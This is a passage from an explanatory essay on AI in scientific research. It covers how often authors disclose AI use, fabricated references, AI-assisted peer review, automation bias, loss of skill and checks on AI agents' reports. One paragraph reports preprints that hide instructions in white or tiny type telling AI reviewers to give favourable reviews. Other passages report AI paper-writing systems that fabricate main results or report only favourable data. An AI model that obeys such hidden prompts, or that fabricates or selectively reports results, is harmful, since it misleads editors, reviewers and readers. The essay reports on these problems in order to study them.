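| He and Bu | 75,172 from leading journals in all fields, 2023 to 2025 | Statements about help with writing, in the methods or acknowledgments | 0.1% |
| He and Bu | Abstracts from the same journals, early 2025 | Estimated share of AI-written text | Roughly 17% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 | Any sign of AI help anywhere in the main text | 89% |
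| Zhan and Moore | 10,000 biology preprints, 2024 and 2025 | Mentions of AI use that software could detect | 30%, or 54% to 58% |

He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments, but many journals want the statement in a separate section before the references, and a few take it in a cover letter that readers never see. Some uses of AI need no statement. Springer Nature, for example, does not ask authors to declare AI copy-editing, so an author who used a chatbot to fix her grammar could be among the 89% without breaking any rule.

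The third study in the table shows how much the disclosure rate depends on how it is measured. Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, used software to find disclosures in 10,000 preprints on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. One of their measures found some disclosure in 54% of preprints in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Another found none in about 70% of the preprints. They had not checked the software against human-labelled papers, so neither figure is safe to rely on. Still, it would take an implausibly large error to bring either disclosure rate down to 0.1%.

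Only 216 of the 10,000 preprints named a tool and gave its purpose in the same passage. About twelve times as many only named the tool. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review that found a similar pattern in 547 environmental science papers that used language models. Authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions they had rejected.

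A reader who learns only that the tablet paper's authors "used an AI system" cannot tell whether the system corrected punctuation or chose the drug.

### Why authors keep quiet

Some authors don't know the rules, and others fear the consequences of disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) gives stigma as a possible reason for He and Bu's low figure. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway that gives this fear some basis. In it, 402 American volunteers judged a scientist who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a doctoral student. They trusted the scientist less, and expected less accurate work, when the helper was a language model. The volunteers were not scientists, and nobody told them how the scientist had checked the output, but a short disclosure statement tells readers little more about that.

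Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against compulsory disclosure, though he admits that he requires it from his own students. He says the rule makes honest authors explain themselves to suspicious reviewers, while dishonest authors can simply not disclose. AI detectors can't enforce it because they examine only the final text, so they can't identify an argument that someone took from a chatbot and put in their own words. The same applies to hypotheses, since a researcher could take the diabetes tablet hypothesis from the agent, write every sentence herself and pass any detector.

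The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* has acted on this reasoning. Its editor, Harlan Krumholz, wrote in an editorial that the journal does not require AI disclosures, although authors must still describe in the methods any AI they used to conduct the research. I think this is the right line, provided that editors treat choosing the hypothesis as part of conducting the research. Many authors would not, since methods sections usually start with the hypothesis already chosen.

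*Back to Basics* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) argues that demanding and vague disclosure requirements have led researchers to hide their AI use. In its preparatory text for a global disclosure standard, the International Science Council (2026) wants researchers to explain what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results, and to distinguish minor help from AI that replaced their own decisions. By that distinction, researchers would need to disclose using AI to choose a drug, but not to correct punctuation.

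### Formulaic papers from public health surveys

One group of papers suggests that reviewers often fail to stop weak claims, which makes disclosure more important. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey examines thousands of Americans and publishes the data, which software can download and analyse in minutes. Anyone can test whether a factor, such as a vitamin level, is associated with a condition, such as depression. Twenty factors and twenty conditions make 400 such pairs. If none were truly related, about 20 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and each could become a paper.

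In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single condition using NHANES, a US national health survey. They found 341 papers in 147 journals. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by 9 October. When they applied a standard correction for testing many pairs at once to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the 28 links were still statistically significant.

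Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools had helped to produce these papers, but the timing of the increase is only indirect evidence. A paper mill (a business that sells ready-made papers) can also produce papers from a template without AI. The study is better evidence about peer review than about AI. Each reviewer saw one association with a respectable *p*-value, and none could see the other 27 associations or the pairs that somebody had tested and dropped. The reviewer of the tablet paper has the same problem on a smaller scale.

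Reviewers could have noticed some faults within a single paper. Some authors analysed only certain years of the survey without giving a reason, and a reviewer who knew the data could have asked them to include the other years.

### Fabricated references

An invented reference is one of the easiest errors in science to check, since anyone can search for the title. Researchers very rarely invent references without AI, and Resnik and Hosseini had not heard of a case. Invented references are therefore a useful test of whether anybody checks AI output before publication.

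Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues ran that test on about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software looked up 97.1 million references in several databases and, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, found 4,046 that did not exist, spread over 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

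| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The true rate of fabricated references is probably higher than the audit found. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, the number each article gets in the main index of biomedical papers. That excluded 23% of all references, and an invented paper is especially likely to lack an identifier.

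Fabricated references are still much rarer in papers than in chatbot output. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model, invented 195 of the 2,736 references it gave on orthopaedic guidelines, or about 7%. At that rate, a list of forty references would contain about three fakes, and the chance of it containing none would be about 5%. If many authors had pasted such lists into their papers unchecked, far more than one paper in 277 would contain fabricated references. Most authors apparently either check their references or find them some other way.

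Journals do little to catch or correct fake references. Reviewers and editors let through 2,810 papers containing them, and Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of those papers remained uncorrected. About nine in ten had only one or two fake references, according to BioMedサーカス.com, a Japanese site for biologists, so most are more likely to be careless than fraudulent. A research-integrity specialist cited in the same article considers real references with inaccurate or biased content the bigger problem. Catching those requires reading the cited papers. Journals that don't run a search that takes seconds to find fake references are unlikely to notice that an AI agent cited forty real papers on diabetes drugs and left out a failed trial.

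Publishers could fix the easy part by checking every reference automatically on submission.

### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers could use AI to catch problems they now miss, but journals and funders restrict its use, mainly to protect confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. The ICMJE recommends that reviewers not upload a manuscript where confidentiality cannot be assured, and that they ask the journal's permission before using AI. The journal of the Japanese Forest Society went further in December 2025 and barred reviewers and editors from uploading unpublished manuscripts to generative AI. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has banned reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI to write their critiques since 2023.

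Many reviewers use AI. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of about 1,600 researchers said they had used it in peer review. A March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers, summarised by BioMedサーカス.com, found that 23.5% used it every time or nearly every time they reviewed a paper. About twice as many used it that often to polish their own writing. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics that Mirończuk cites, more than 60% objected to AI writing the first draft of a review, but 57% accepted reviewers asking it questions about the manuscript.

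Studies of AI-assisted review have mostly measured whether it resembles human review or whether reviewers like it. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang et al., 2024) compared GPT-4's comments on papers from *Nature* journals with those of the real reviewers. About 31% of GPT-4's points matched one that a human had made, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed on about 29%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a reviewer about as often as another reviewer did, which is a modest standard when reviewers find three errors in nine. In a randomised trial on more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 machine-learning conference, Thakkar and colleagues gave some reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those reviewers revised them. Neither study measured whether fewer wrong claims were published.

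A study of whether AI helps reviewers catch bad AI-derived claims would plant errors in papers, as Schroter and colleagues did, and compare reviewers with and without AI. It should include errors that AI agents make, such as omitting a negative trial or relying on a drug concentration in cell experiments that no tablet could produce in the body. Current models would probably do well on the second, which only requires comparing two published numbers. Neither human reviewers nor AI can identify drugs that the laboratory tested but did not report.

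Greenbaum warns of a machine-to-machine loop, in which AI reviewers approve manuscripts written by other AI systems trained on the same literature. If both systems undervalue older drugs, the review will not catch the error. Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 preprints containing instructions to give a favourable review, typically in white or tiny type that a human reader would not see. At Agents4Science, the conference with AI authors, human experts made the final judgement.

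### Limits on AI-written grant applications

Funders see AI-generated hypotheses before journals do, because a grant application is mostly a proposal to test an idea. Since September 2025, NIH has not considered applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas, and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. One reason it gave was that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* reports that two large British funders, UKRI and Wellcome, want transparency about AI but do not prescribe a format.

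The cap is easy to enforce and directly addresses the flood of applications. The rule on originality is much harder to apply to a case like the diabetes tablet. The agent proposed the drug, but the lead researcher chose the disease, checked the evidence and designed the experiment. If she applies for money to test the tablet in mice, most of the application will be human work, but its central idea will have come from the agent. A strict reading of the rule would give her a reason to hide the agent's part from reviewers, who need to know about it. I would rather NIH asked applicants where the idea came from and judged the case for testing it.

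### A record of decisions

Journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and AI systems now help decide what to study. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*), Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

The timing of disclosure matters because researchers who use AI informally at many stages may be unable to reconstruct afterwards what they did, as Research Information points out. *TRACE* (2026) proposes that at each step a named researcher accept, return or refuse an agent's work in their own words before it can enter the shared project. The record also lists the consequential choices the agent made along the way. In one example, an agent revising a manuscript in response to reviewers' comments drops a citation and reorders two hypotheses.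 Without the list, those changes would become part of the paper although nobody had decided on them.

Such a record for the diabetes tablet might look like this. Several of the fields come from *Disclosure is not documentation* and the template in the University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research*. *Disclosure is not documentation* lists the task, tool, input, handling of the output and human check. In the Göttingen template, the user marks each output as accepted, modified or rejected.

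| Date | Choice | What the agent supplied | What people decided, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Which drugs to consider | A ranked list of 20 approved drugs, from the second of two runs | Accepted as candidates only. The first run included drugs no longer on sale. Prompts and both lists saved |
| 6 March | Which drugs to test | Advice to test the top three | Modified. The lead researcher tested numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Number 3 can damage the heart and number 6 was unavailable |
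| 12 March | Which earlier studies to cite | Forty references | Modified. She opened all forty. A pharmacologist searched separately and added a failed trial |
| 20 May | Which results to report | A draft that mentioned only the diabetes tablet | Rejected. The paper reports all five drugs, of which one worked |
| 28 May | How to explain the result | A claim that the tablet improves the cells' energy supply | Rejected, because no experiment had tested it. The paper reports survival only |

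A reviewer with this table could do much more than one told only that "the authors used an AI system". She would know that the tablet was the only one of five drugs to succeed, and could ask for a repeat experiment before accepting the result. The failed trial would lead her to the pharmacologist. She could also check the saved lists to see whether the first run had ranked the diabetes tablet first as well.

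### What the record costs and what it misses

Five entries at ten minutes each would take less than an hour. Even a project with thirty such choices would need about five hours, which is little compared with a few months of cell culture. The time needed becomes a serious problem when an agent works alone for long periods. The agents that found Anthropic's enzyme system worked through 949 sessions, and no person could write an entry for every choice the agents made.

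Somebody then has to decide which choices were consequential. If the agent decides, it may leave out one that turns out to matter, such as excluding a drug because of an outdated safety warning. A partial solution is to store the full log automatically and have people write entries only where the project changed direction. Investigators could consult the log if the claim failed, although most logs would go unread.

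The record also gives more work to reviewers, who already have too little time. Journals might do better to publish it with the paper and ask editors to inspect a random sample. Companies would object to publishing the failed candidates because rivals could use them, so they might have to deposit a sealed copy and open it later. A dated deposit would also make it harder to write the record after the results are in.

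Disclosure would not make lying impossible. A researcher who tested ten drugs could record only five, or rerun the agent to get a convincing list for a drug she had already chosen. The record would also omit whole groups of candidates among the thousands of drugs that never reached the top 20.

The table also cannot show authorial warrant, the ability to understand and defend the claim. The entry "She opened all forty" would read the same whether the lead researcher spent an afternoon or a week on the references, so a reviewer would have to ask her to find out.

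## Whether scientists can still check what AI proposes

A decision record can show that the lead researcher opened all forty references, but not whether she could have noticed anything wrong with them. All four positions on responsibility assume that somebody could. If scientists cannot find the errors in an agent's work, it is unfair to make authors answer for everything, and no contributor can honestly vouch for the part the agent shaped. The case for holding the agent's maker responsible would then be much stronger. Even people who think only testing matters need someone who can tell a good test from a bad one.

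Scrutiny is meaningful when the person checking can find an error, has time to look for it and has the power to stop the claim. The statisticians who examined the Duke chemotherapy predictors had the ability and took the time, but they had no power over the trials, which carried on. The lead researcher on the diabetes tablet can withdraw her paper whenever she likes, but she doesn't know much pharmacology. Branda and Ciccozzi argue in *The comfort of automation* that human oversight across the life sciences depends on skills, time, incentives and infrastructure, so an organisation cannot simply switch it on.

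### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong suggestion, such as testing a drug that the agent ranked first for a bad reason. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking the failed trial that the agent left out.

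*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

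| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the mammograms and were free to disagree with the AI, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A test of whether someone can find an AI's error therefore has to show them the AI's answer, because a radiologist who rates a mammogram correctly alone may not do so when shown a confident wrong suggestion.

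The size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic, where doctors would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The middle column also includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have alone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study outside simulation, in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

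People can also fail to use correct AI output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could consult it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Checking AI output requires accepting correct answers as well as rejecting errors, and these studies suggest that doctors often struggle to tell them apart.

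In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it. In pharmacology, the muscle biologist is like the less experienced doctors. She has the most to gain from the agent but is also the least likely to notice that its list is biased.

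None of these experiments asked scientists to judge a new hypothesis, where the correct answer is not yet known. The bias may well be worse there, because *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again in a minute, but checking an agent's page of argument about a diabetes drug could take days. That page is a kind of explanation, and the same paper reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

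### Loss of skill

Scientists who can check an agent's analysis usually learned by doing such analyses themselves. If they stop, they may lose the ability. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

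If the software caused the fall, three months was enough for experienced doctors to get worse at an important task. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. The researchers later described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply printed with the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

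A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
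|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of the size seen in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period could plausibly have been as low as 0.76 times the odds before it, equivalent to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

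Van de Sande and colleagues argue that even a real decline in skill might be harmless. When a machine reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and spend their attention elsewhere, which they call skill reallocation. They consider this dangerous only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the machine is unavailable or misleading. A biologist who no longer writes her own statistical code has lost little if she can still recognise an implausible result, but a student who has never analysed a messy data set may not know what one looks like.

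### Illusions of understanding

A scientist may also fail to check an agent's work because she believes she already understands it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe three forms of this mistake. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that can be tested with AI tools. In an illusion of objectivity, they think an AI tool reflects no particular point of view, although it is shaped by its training data and its makers' choices.

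The muscle biologist could have all three. She reads a clear account of how the diabetes tablet affects muscle and feels she understands the effect. The agent's list of 20 drugs seems to cover the possibilities, although it left out every drug that few people have written about. And she may trust the ranking more than a colleague's opinion because the agent seems to have no pet theory.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a partial test of the claim about breadth, in which Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another. This is evidence that science narrows,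 though ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. It does not show that scientists were under an illusion, because nobody asked them how broad they thought their work was.

The illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work, is older than AI. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. After trying to explain them, people lowered their ratings. A laboratory could use the same method. The lead researcher would close the agent's report, write down step by step how the tablet is supposed to protect muscle, mark each step she cannot support, and check those steps first.

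### Tools that link statements to their sources

Some newer systems try to make checking easier by linking each statement to its source. The best measured is Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a scientist gives the system a research goal and a data set, and it alternates between analysing data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code that produced it.

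Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative and asked outside experts to judge whether the statements were accurate. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or references, so they had to do their own analysis or search. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
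|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

The company designed this test and picked the reports, but the test was fairly strict because the experts could not see Kosmos's own evidence. The figure for synthesis is the most worrying, since hypotheses usually appear there, but it is also the least certain. It is based on only 19 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

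All 19 of those statements came with a source, so a link does not make a statement true. In one of Kosmos's successes, its makers gave it unpublished data on the brains of mice in a protective state of low body temperature. Nine of its top 15 chemicals were also in the human scientists' top 15, and its estimates of how much they changed were almost identical to the scientists'. Kosmos also concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. But the data only recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion was not definitive. Someone who followed the link would have found real data and correct code, but would still have needed some biochemistry to see the problem.

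Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a product that saves the code, software environment and full message history behind each figure. A second agent looks for incorrect citations, numbers it cannot trace and figures that do not match their code. Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute has used the product to produce about ten long literature reviews, with AI reviewers checking the citations. His team had previously needed up to two years for one. Anthropic does not report how many errors the reviewing agent catches or misses, so it is hard to say how far to trust these reviews.

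*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026), published by Google, describes an extension of Co-Scientist that writes whole papers. One module compares the numbers in a draft with a log of the code's output and removes statements that don't match. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of the resulting papers. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, gives the results for 150 papers. Experts found fabricated main results in 4% of papers from the full system, 46% from the same system without its reliability modules and 90% from a rival system.

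That is a large improvement, although Google's team ran the comparison. The log covers code, not laboratory work. For the diabetes tablet, it could show that the software counted 75% of cells as alive, but not that the right drug was in the dish. Samuel Schmidgall also said that the papers still sometimes described methods that did not match the code, or reported only the favourable data. A checker that compares numbers will not catch selective reporting, because every number left in the paper is real.

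Other tools have similar limits. *ScientistCrew* (2026) uses ordinary code to recompute numbers and confirm quotations, while AI agents judge questions such as whether a paper supports a sentence. But a number can be real and still come from the wrong experiment, so a researcher who finds a reported 75% in the data may stop checking too early. The biology tool *Plato-Bio* (2026) has built-in checks that its developers describe as heuristic, not as an independent repeat of each analysis.

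*Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 research projects carried out by AI agents, comparing each paper with its code and then running the code. Running the code reproduced the reported results for only 33 projects. Eight of those 33 still had a discrepancy between the paper and the code or another fault, such as data leakage. Rerunning the code alone would not have revealed these faults, but reading it alongside the paper exposed them in seven of the eight projects.

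Some errors happen while AI is collecting data, before there is anything to link to. Laura Luebbert and colleagues asked AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database, using 120 queries whose correct answers they had worked out by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, depending on the agent. For one query about Ebola, the correct answer was 266 sequences, but one model returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts.

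The two smallest sets were visibly incomplete. The set of 106 looked plausible but contained no sequences from Guinea, and an analysis based on it dated the start of the 2014 outbreak to April instead of January. Even a perfect record of that analysis would still trace it to 106 genuine sequences. When the researchers gave the agents a conventional program that fetches the data in a fixed way, every agent's accuracy rose above 90%. Luebbert expects newer models to need such programs less. But a program that does the same thing every time is easier to audit, and one person can test it thoroughly for everyone who uses it.

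### Choosing which statements to check

Suppose the agent's report on the diabetes tablet contains 100 statements, of which 20 are wrong, roughly the rate that experts found for Kosmos. The lead researcher has time to check ten. If she picks them at random, the chance that all ten are correct is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

She will therefore find at least one error about 90% of the time, but on average she will find only two of the 20.

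Suppose the case depends entirely on one statement, that the usual dose of the tablet produces a high enough concentration in muscle. Her random sample includes that statement only 10% of the time. If it has the same 20% chance of being wrong as the others, she will miss a fatal error in 18% of such reports (0.2 × 0.9). If it is a synthesis and is wrong as often as Kosmos's syntheses were, she will miss the error in about 38%. She would need to check 90 randomly chosen statements to have a 90% chance of including this one. She could instead read the report, notice that the case depends on this statement and check it first.

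Random checks test whether the report as a whole is careless, not whether its decisive statement is correct. If the laboratory returns any report in which a random sample of ten statements contains an error, it will return about 90% of reports as bad as this one. But if the only wrong statement in a report is the decisive one, the laboratory will accept the report 90% of the time. As AI systems make fewer errors, random checks will become less useful for finding those that remain.

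A sensible plan is to check the statements that matter most and add a few others at random. The amount of checking should depend on what would happen if a statement were wrong:

| Statement in the agent's report | If it is wrong | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet has been on sale for twenty years | The introduction contains a mistake | None, unless it falls in the random sample |
| Several studies link the faulty process to muscle wasting | The case is weaker | Read the two strongest studies and search for contrary ones |
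| The usual dose reaches an effective concentration in muscle | The case collapses | Have a pharmacologist find the original measurements |
| The tablet is safe for people with this disease | A later trial could hurt someone | Have a specialist examine the safety data before anyone plans a trial |

The plan depends on the researcher recognising which statements are decisive, and the agent's emphasis may mislead her. If the report has a page on how the tablet works and half a line on dose, she may spend her time checking the mechanism. Checking the report's statements also cannot reveal what it leaves out, such as the failed trial.

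### Practices that might help

Several practices could make checking more effective, but few have been tested on scientists who are judging AI-generated hypotheses.

The easiest safeguard is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI recommendation, such as asking them to decide first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The participants were not experts, and they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. Before reading an AI agent's case for a drug, the lead researcher could write down what evidence would make her reject it. This would take ten minutes and is worth doing even though the evidence is limited.

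Tracing decisive claims to the raw data has worked well. The Duke trials, for example, ended after the National Cancer Institute demanded the raw data. But the Ebola example shows that whoever traces a claim also needs to ask whether the data are complete. A researcher who knows roughly how many sequences to expect would question a set of only 106.

Independent re-analysis takes more work and catches more mistakes. It works best when the second analyst starts from the question and the data without seeing the first analysis, as the experts who judged Kosmos did. A second analyst who only runs the agent's code will usually repeat its mistakes. Most laboratories can realistically do a full re-analysis only for the main result.

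A laboratory can measure how well a researcher checks an agent's report by planting errors in it. Suppose a colleague secretly adds ten false statements, and the lead researcher reads the whole report and finds six of them along with 12 genuine errors. She appears to catch about 60% of errors, so the report probably contained about 20 genuine ones (12 / 0.6), and about eight remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely when a person invents them quickly. The colleague must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards. Running the exercise occasionally on an old report would avoid the risk of leaving false statements in a report still in use, and would still show whether the laboratory's checking works.

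A second AI system is a good critic for some purposes. Google's results suggest that automatic checks can remove most fabricated numbers, and a machine can check a long reference list without its attention lapsing. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that critics built from similar models can only choose among ideas that those models already tend to produce. The 12 models that converged on similar hypotheses came from four providers, so using a critic from a different company may not help much. It would probably help more to give the critic different information, such as a registry of clinical trials, and ask it only to find evidence against the tablet.

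Preregistration means publicly recording a hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data, which stops researchers from changing the hypothesis after seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only two did, though other things also changed over those decades.

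*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes a central registry for all AI-generated hypotheses. This could show how often each system is right, a figure laboratories need to estimate how many of their positive results are false. But a system that scores millions of drug-disease pairs would fill the registry with entries nobody intends to test. Registering only the hypotheses a laboratory has decided to test would be more manageable and would still show which ones failed.

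The last practice is to protect training in basic skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well people do with and without it. The evidence on trainees is mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that training with AI improved the doctors' later colonoscopies. Audits are therefore the better first step, since they would show whether a laboratory has a problem before it gives up the tool. A doctoral student could analyse one data set a year unaided, and her supervisor could compare the result with her usual work.

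### Whether checking cancels the gain in speed

Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run of Kosmos does about 4.1 months of expert work. They allow 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, which comes to about 707 hours. If checking a statement takes two hours, checking all 100 statements in a report would take 200 hours, or more than a month. Checking only the ten that matter most would take 20 hours, so the laboratory would keep nearly all of the time saved.

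The estimate overstates the time AI saves, because no scientist would have read 1,500 papers. If she had read 100 papers and done 20 analyses, the work would have taken her about 65 hours, and 20 hours of checking would use up almost a third of the saving. But in biomedicine, the experiment usually takes longest. The lead researcher's cell cultures took more than two months, so spending three days first on checking the dose and the earlier trials would hardly delay the paper, and could keep her from running the wrong experiment.

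The objection is much stronger for a laboratory that runs an agent every day. At 20 hours a report, one person can properly check about two reports a week. The laboratory can act on only two reports a week, or act on more without knowing which are sound. Branda and Ciccozzi note that institutions often reward speed and treat critical analysis as inefficient, so the second option will tempt many laboratories.

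They also report that people show less automation bias when they know they are accountable, and more when they have too much work. This gives some support to the view that named authors should answer for what they publish, since accountability may make them check more carefully. But a university that holds its scientists responsible for an agent's claims while expecting five papers a year instead of two would undermine the checking it relies on. If it wants the checking done, it has to count those hours as part of the research and let the person who does it hold back a paper.

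## Who answers in a drug submission

A laboratory can publish an unchecked claim about the diabetes tablet if a journal accepts it. Testing the tablet in a trial is harder, because the law on drug trials requires designated people to check each part of the work and some of them to sign for it. The main rules, which are much older than current AI, assign duties according to what people do in the trial, regardless of whether a person or an AI had the idea.

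### Who signs for what

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a sponsor "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". Before giving a new drug to people, the sponsor files laboratory and animal results and its reasons for the study with FDA, which then has 30 days to stop the trial. The sponsor must also choose qualified doctors, monitor their work and report serious new side effects.

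A sponsor can transfer these duties to a contractor, but only in writing, and the contractor must be a person or a company, not an AI agent. The company that makes the agent has no duties in the trial unless it agrees to take some on.

The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a particular hospital. She signs a separate statement promising to conduct or supervise the trial personally, follow the plan and obtain patients' consent. An ethics board must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial may produce. In a small university trial of the diabetes tablet, one doctor could be both sponsor and investigator, but the ethics board would still be separate.

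Whoever signs the marketing application after the trials certifies that the data are true to the best of their knowledge, and a deliberately false statement is a crime. FDA then judges whether the trials were adequate and well controlled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the usual features of such trials, such as a clear protocol, suitable controls, unbiased assignment of patients and reliable measures of response, none of which concerns who proposed the drug.

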